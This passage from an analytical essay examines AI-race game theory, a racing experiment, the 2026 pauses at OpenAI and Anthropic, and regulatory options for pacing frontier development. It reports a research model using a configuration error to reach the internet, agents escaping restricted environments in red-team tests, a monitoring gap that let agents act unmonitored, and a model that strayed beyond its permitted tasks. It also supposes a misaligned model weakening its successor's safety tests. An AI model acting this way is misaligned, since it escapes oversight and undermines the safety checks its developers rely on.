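Gan's companies look much less cooperative than Fudenberg and Koh's. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, far above the high cutoff in the worked case. Gan's companies race anyway because each one sets its research share once and can't respond if a rival breaks away. No company can threaten to race in response, so nothing enforces a promise to hold back. Gan acknowledges that letting companies react to one another could change the result. A voluntary slowdown therefore depends heavily on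 whether rivals can detect a breach and respond before the company that broke away benefits.

### What happens as more companies join

Gan's model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two companies and 81% with four or five, when research reaches the highest level the model allows. The risk rises because each company bears a smaller part of the harm it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. This calculation assumes that each new company brings its own computing power, but that the danger from each one shrinks so that the total stays the same at any given speed. If the danger from each company doesn't shrink, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan tested.

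Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry shifts some of them from safety to speed. AI as capable as people then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

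They also find that building such an AI has a positive expected value for a company only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though the expected value is negative. For example, suppose success is worth 10 to a company, disaster is worth −20, and each has a 50% chance. Building the AI has an expected value of −5. But if a rival would otherwise build it at the same risk, not building it has an expected value of −10, because the company gets nothing if the rival succeeds and still suffers the disaster if the rival fails. So the company would rather build the AI itself, even though it would be better off if nobody did.

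This depends on the extra companies sharing a fixed pool of chips and staff. In practice, a new company may bring in money that would have gone to another industry, or buy chips its rivals would have used. The paper also finds that giving each company more resources always speeds up the industry, but can make the result safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of companies is above the critical number.

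### How people behave in a small race

In all these models, companies correctly work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, paired them up and told each to act as a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time.

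In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more. Each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

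The winner also risked losing everything. The chance depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, and its maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The design builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the danger also falls on the player who takes the risk.

The maximum risk should have strongly affected players' choices. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn 61.2 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27.2 if it was 60%, and 6.8 if it was 90%. Yet from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected players'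 general attitude to risk to matter, but found no evidence that it did.

Part of the reason may be that taking a little risk could be very profitable. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against an opponent who never did, would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that strategy would be worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. A rational player would therefore want to get slightly ahead, but the two players can't both be ahead at once.

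The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind was associated with slightly lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these later analyses don't establish causation. Showing that falling behind makes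 people take more risks would require a new experiment designed to test this effect.

The players were also members of the public competing for a couple of pounds, and the danger fell only on the winner. In the case that worries people most, a disaster would hurt the loser too, so the experiment can't show whether a shared danger would make people hold back. The players' copying of each other is still relevant to the middle region, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If executives copy their rivals as these players did, one visibly reckless act could turn a slowdown into a race.

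Researchers can't simply substitute AI players for a larger human sample. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings.

### Where real companies differ from the models

Real companies don't agree on the hazard. Suppose in the worked case one company believes it is 0.03 a year and the other believes it is 0.10. The first prefers racing whatever its rival does. The second would slow down if its rival did too, but it knows its rival won't, so it also races. The less worried company can therefore decide the outcome for both, and convincing it that the danger is real might do more to slow them both down than any promise from its rival.

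The cutoffs also depend on how fast profits grow. In the worked case, a company going at full speed while its rival stands still raises its profit by about a third each year. If its profit tripled each year instead, *α* would be about 1.1 and the upper cutoff would be 0.55, equivalent to a 42% chance of disaster within a year. A company in a booming market may therefore not slow down alone unless it expects disaster quite soon.

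Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. This makes a slowdown look useful, because each month of waiting adds a month of safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing leaves time for less safety research at each level of capability. But the bootstrapping plan relies on more capable AI doing the safety research faster. If most of the progress depends on better models, waiting with the current ones will achieve less. Waiting could instead achieve more if a company that slows down moves its idle agents and chips to safety research.

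In Gan's model, a slowdown has no value without safety research. If nobody learns anything during the extra months, the companies only spend longer exposed to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. So a company has less reason to give up its lead if it doubts that AI researchers will produce safety work it can trust.

Companies may also have motives other than profit. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier if companies cared about the harm to others. Many people at AI companies do care. But if they also think their rivals would build a dangerous AI or use a safe one badly, they could conclude that their own company has to win to prevent a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude toward rivals high enmity, and it makes a race more dangerous.

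Finally, a threat to race forever after a single breach works only if companies read each other correctly. A rival's model might improve suddenly because of a lucky discovery, even though the rival hasn't sped up. If there is a 10% chance each year that one company mistakes such a jump for cheating, there is a 65% chance that this will end the pacing within ten years. Companies could reduce the risk by responding more mildly, for example by racing for six months and then offering to pace again, but that would also deter cheating less.

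## What developers did when they tried to slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can both prefer a slowdown and still race because each expects the other to race. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work for safety reasons, which provides some evidence of what real companies do. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it covers only a few months.

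| When | What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
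| October | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a successor came out in November | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

These lengths are hard to interpret without knowing what work continued, what the company gave up and what its rivals did in the meantime.

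### Anthropic's dropped pledge and OpenAI's August pause

In February, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own work. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model reasons the same way, because slowing down alone would reduce its profit and leave the danger in place. The change also shows the weakness of a voluntary pledge, which a company can withdraw just when keeping it becomes expensive.

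OpenAI announced the first large slowdown on 18 August. It had recently dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and early findings suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. During that time it secured its research environments, attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources toward safety.

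Business Today reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" after the attack.

OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, but it released an upgraded model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. OpenAI had restarted its largest run by then, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after telling the public that it was slowing down. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, but customers would hardly have noticed.

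### The September essay and OpenAI's second pause

Within a week of Astra's release, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that racing ahead at all costs looks absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though getting them to agree might be hard.

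OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were taking up so much computing power. A company this short of computing power may lose less from a training pause than it seems to, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. But this works only while its current model is good enough to attract them.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

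- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
- **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

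Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. Amodei described some forms of the second step as "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a joint slowdown could be illegal even if every company wanted one.

Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the idea, while President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In posts summarised in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman added that progress should be slower than it could be, and that competition between American companies did not excuse recklessness.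 He thought companies should first do what they could on their own, and would need governments mostly for international coordination. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed a deliberate pace.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. If each company delays its own models when it finds a problem, nobody needs an agreement. But this works only if every company looks hard for problems and accepts the delay when it finds one, and competition discourages both.

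OpenAI had to stop again eight days after Amodei's essay. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so the company suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

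The 11 days produced definite improvements, which also benefited other users of the same software. But nearly all of that work improved control rather than alignment, and outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

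During those 11 days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies must have planned these launches long before, so the timing isn't evidence that they took advantage of OpenAI's pause, but it does show that neither waited. Google did show some caution. It restricted access to Argon at first, and the model was still in its evaluation period in late October, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

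On 29 September, the day before Google's announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei points out that it recommends steps like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and a company could follow all of it without slowing its training.

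The day before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. This was probably the clearest sacrifice of the autumn, since the model was almost ready to sell. Customers still had a newer Astra model in November.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's call for limits

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. He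 also says that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks was about half of the lead it gave up. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, as METR estimates, six weeks of progress today equals about twelve weeks of progress then.

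UA.News reports, citing the notes to Amodei's essay, that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. But Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. This makes the promise more useful than a fixed date would be, although Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied.

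Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Even 150 people would be under 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but they would be a much larger share of the people who build its models. The moves could matter more than the six weeks, because people can take on the alignment work that AI can't speed up. How much they help depends on how many of these people do alignment research and how many work on computer security. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for capability research.

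A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

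That complaint matches the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model. As a small remedy, OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this is commercially sensitive. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't check the figures, because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits they are hard to compare between companies. Altman and Brockman also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

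### What a delay costs a company

Anthropic's preparations to go public produced unusually detailed information about the pressures on an AI company. Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that American companies file before a listing. It published the full version in late October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion.

Revenue depends heavily on having a good recent model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. thezvi calls this disappointing by the company's own standards and thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of its recent models and were impressed by Astra. Others attribute it to the season. If thezvi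 is right, customers can change suppliers within a few months, and a company that slows down will soon lose revenue.

As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter, and a six-week delay postponed all of that growth by six weeks, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The true cost is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving and selling its existing models during the delay. It would be larger if customers who left for a rival did not come back.

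Anthropic's spending is much less flexible than its revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. If Anthropic grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

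Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. During a delay, Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, but it would have to pay for them either way.

Anthropic could afford these sums for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge for changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Thezvi calculates that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The pressure to keep up therefore comes more from commitments that only a much larger company could meet than from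 current bills.

A stock-market listing also adds pressure not to slow down, though Anthropic's shareholders could not easily block a slowdown by vote. According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. A falling share price could still make it harder to raise money or to keep employees who own shares. David Hsu of the Wharton business school, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says Anthropic wants investors' money for a race toward AI that acts more independently, even though it admits that safety might not keep up.

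Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But thezvi also reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. An investor who believes the second warning has good reason to dislike any long slowdown that rivals don't share.

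Thezvi concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. About five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining without waiting for anyone else. This was more than the company's investors had reason to expect, but a six-week delay is much less than the sustained pacing Amodei wants from the whole industry.

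### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei believes that competition can make companies more reckless but can also make them safer, which he calls the "race to the top". When hiring, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

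He admits that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The delay in pretraining is a good example, but outsiders can't judge many of the other cases without knowing what the company had otherwise planned to do.

The spread of embedded evaluators is the best evidence for his theory in the 2026 record. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, OpenAI soon promised to match it, and by the end of the month the White House accord was recommending similar steps to the whole industry. The practice spread quickly for one that exposes a company's internal work to outsiders. The cause is less clear, because OpenAI had already let METR's investigators onto its premises in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and might have moved in this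 direction anyway. The practice also spread through public statements by chief executives, which is a different mechanism from job candidates choosing between offers.

thezvi has doubts about how far the practice really spread. The newsletter praises both commitments but reports that neither company gives evaluators the full access that it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. It also suggests that candidates may exaggerate. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise the company's safety work, and rivals that hear about it could get a false impression of what attracts people.

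Thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic's race to the top requires it to race to superintelligence as well, which encourages others to do both. If the best practice the race produces is still inadequate, making everyone adopt it doesn't justify the extra speed. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic didn't lead the field, someone else would, and would set a worse example. Whether that reply holds depends on how much slower the field would be without Anthropic, which nobody can measure.

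Developers have not yet copied each other's delays as they have copied the practice of admitting evaluators. No rival is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did in August or September, and OpenAI answered Anthropic's November delay with a proposal for common limits. A company that admits a few evaluators spends some money and gives up some secrecy, but one that delays gives up part of its lead, and a rival that also delays loses the chance to gain ground. So the race to the top may not spread delays, even if it spreads practices that require less sacrifice.

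### How much the companies gave up

Companies have sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI stopped training twice and abandoned a release. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a race where leads last a few months, during the same month as its stock-market listing. Neither had a guarantee that anyone would follow. In the simplest payoff table, where each company does better by racing whatever the other does, neither would have slowed down.

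Still, each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result. After agents have attacked another company's systems, continuing as before risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so a short pause may be profitable as well as cautious. These pauses are evidence that companies react to visible danger. We can infer little from them about what a company would do if its tests looked fine but were hard to trust, which is when alignment researchers most want extra time. Only Anthropic's delay resembles that case, and Anthropic is the only source for the claim that there was no incident.

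The pauses may also have hurt the companies less than they implied. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, but this evidently did not stop it from gaining ground. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to take more short pauses, but it makes the August pause weaker evidence that they would accept a serious loss.

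If the plan for automated alignment research requires six months of checking before each generation of AI helps build the next, a company would have to hold back for far longer than any of these pauses, and do so for every generation. Six weeks can be enough to secure a computing cluster or move staff, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out whether ten safety tests with reassuring results share a hidden flaw.

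The companies do not claim that they can manage a longer slowdown alone. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on pace. OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September, although its November proposal leaves the limits to an agreement between companies. These requests don't prove that voluntary restraint has failed, because a company might slow down willingly and still want a law to bind its rivals. But the people making them know their companies' incentives better than outsiders do, and they expect those incentives to be too strong for companies to restrain themselves.

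### Whether the calls serve the companies that make them

Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape, for their own benefit, the laws meant to restrain them. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. UA.News reports that critics gained a new argument in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

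The economist Alex Tabarrok is unconvinced by the charge because, he says, real capture tends to happen slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. Some of Amodei's November proposals would also be inconvenient for Anthropic, which would have fewer constraints under a single weak national law that gave it immunity from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

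Whether a rule favours large companies depends on what it requires. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a company with revenue of $100 million. A limit on how fast the most capable models can advance favours smaller companies, because it holds back the leaders while the others catch up. Legislators could exempt small developers from the audit and evaluation requirements until their models approached the frontier, and should be suspicious of any large company that objected.

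The leading companies might profit from a common limit. In Gan's model, the common rule that makes catastrophe much less likely also maximises the companies' joint profits. So OpenAI and Anthropic could be sincere about the danger and also stand to gain from a law that made them both slow down.

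## Choosing measures that could buy time

A law that makes rival companies slow down together has to limit something that inspectors can check. In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for such a law. Risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators would give the government more information about what companies are doing, but wouldn't limit their speed. The limits would come from a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for capability research.

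| Measure | What it restricts | Who would enforce it | How evasion would show | Time it might buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Using a new model to improve later ones | A federal agency, with help from evaluators inside the company | Records of the new model doing capability research | About 2 months before full automation of AI research |
| Compute cap | Computing power for capability research | Auditors who can see how a company uses its chips | Chip use that matches neither customer traffic nor published research | About 10 months in one model |
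| Capability thresholds tied to proof of safety | Training or using a model without enough evidence that it is safe | A government agency, with outside assessors | Often it wouldn't, because a weak safety case can look like a strong one | As long as the proof takes |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Whoever acts on their reports | Refused access, or findings that contradict the company's | None by themselves |
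| Agreement between the United States and China | Any of the above, in both countries | Both governments | Undeclared data centres | Years, possibly decades |

### What a waiting period stops and what it allows

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from using AI for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He wants the law to set a threshold between these extremes by making a company wait before it uses a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

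Anthropic's own trial sets a 14-day period in which the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. People and older models can continue capability research, and the wording of the commitment does not stop Anthropic from selling the new model to customers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

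A company can keep using its older models while it waits, so it loses much less time than it spends waiting. If a new model makes research 20% faster, 75 days of work with the old model would have taken 62.5 days with the new one, so a 75-day wait delays research by 12.5 days. A 14-day wait delays it by a little over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 37.5 days for the longer wait and seven days for the shorter one.

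A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when people most want a slowdown. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself rapidly would give up little by agreeing to one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point about a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. It adds that the public would usually get a model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, so outsiders would have months to find its faults.

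The exemption for safety work is risky because it lets a company assign a model to alignment research before anyone has had time to examine it. A misaligned model could do the most harm there, by weakening the tests for its successor. A developer could avoid this by letting the new model run experiments during the wait but keeping it away from the safety assessment.

The exemption is also the easiest way to cheat, since much research helps both safety and capabilities. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell which uses of a model count as AI research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic currently decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check its decisions. It compares the trial to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless software enforces them.

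The words "significantly greater" leave another gap. A company could release ten updates, each 5% better than the last and too small to trigger a wait, and end up with a model 63% better than the one it started with. Legislators could close it by requiring that each update be compared with the last model that went through a full wait.

### How much delay to expect

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these waits. He looked at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

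| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls these assumptions generous. The figures for 14 days are based on Anthropic keeping to the practice throughout the period of rapid progress. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the real delays could be much longer or shorter. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during it. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

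No federal law is likely to be in force by January 2027. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog says that an American agency must usually publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which takes 12 to 24 months, and that a judge can then suspend the rule while companies challenge it. The commenter's credentials are unknown, but on that timetable a rule begun in December 2026 would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, so the rule might come too late to affect it.

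The group thinks the government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. The reader doubts that existing laws allow this. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the government direct industry in an emergency, but Congress wrote it to increase production, and nobody has used it to limit what data centres do.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström estimates the value of Anthropic's 14 days more simply. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, a deliberately generous figure because it assumes no progress during the waits. If the older models keep working and each new one is 20% faster, six waits of 14 days delay the final model by only 14 days in total, and six waits of 75 days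 delay it by 75. These totals are close to Lifland's medians for the first milestone, though partly by luck, since both the 20% and the six generations are guesses.

A 90-day wait would also give evaluators 90 days with each model before that model influenced the next, even if the wait barely changed when powerful AI arrived. The bootstrapping plan needs this interval at every step. In the earlier example of a company that takes six months to check each generation, a 90-day wait would protect half of that time from competition.

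### Why the AI Futures Project prefers compute caps

A compute cap would limit the chips companies could use for research, but not which models they could use. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. As a stopgap, the government could require companies to use all of it for customers, which would amount to a pause.

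Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so auditors would not have to judge whether each experiment counted as safety research. A company that tried to do capability research with this computing power would pay the full cost and share the findings with its rivals. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of 5%, allow some redactions and raise the figure once the arrangement worked.

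The 70% for customer use has loopholes too. A company could sell access to its models to a friendly firm, which would use them to generate training data and sell the data back. The company could also train new models on the records of what customers did. The group would forbid both, and its auditors would have extensive internal access to check that customers had actually used the computing power listed as theirs.

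Gan's model gives some idea of how much time a cap could buy. If companies put *x*% of their computing power into capability research, instead of the 50% with which they finish in 18 months, the number of months becomes approximately

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ *x*))

Halving the share to 25% adds only four months. This is partly because speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so a quarter of the computing power still gives half the speed. Gan also assumes that a company's total computing power doubles every six months. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety research to help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so its proposal is equivalent to an *x* of 10. The journey then takes about 28 months, ten more than before.

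A fixed percentage cap also weakens over time. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months, cutting the share used for capability research from 50% to 10% holds that research below its original amount of computing power for only 14 months. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the percentages if progress is too fast.

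The group prefers caps to safety-based thresholds mainly because a share of computing power is a number. An inspector who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch, because the records would show the breach. A cap also treats every company alike, while a government could use a judgement about safety to punish a company it disliked. But in September Amodei suggested that companies could get round limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to improve AI, more easily than tests of how a model behaves, according to NDTV Profit. The group and Amodei may be talking about different kinds of evasion. Auditors can prove that a company used too many chips, but a company that finds a more efficient algorithm can speed up without using more chips.

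### The case for thresholds

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model that passes certain capability levels, unless safety and security have improved to match. A company would have to stop only until it had strong evidence of those improvements, so one that already had it could continue immediately.

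This approach concentrates the delay in the most dangerous period. A fixed compute cap causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. In Gan's illustrative numbers, racing companies complete the climb in capability in 18 months, and the second half, which carries three quarters of the danger, takes only the last three. Thresholds also reward precautions that a cap does not, such as choosing a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read, or withdrawing a model that the company has caught trying to influence its successor's aims. In August the AI Futures Project called a well-run system of this kind its best guess at the ideal, but by December, according to Lifland, it had decided that this was the wrong approach for now.

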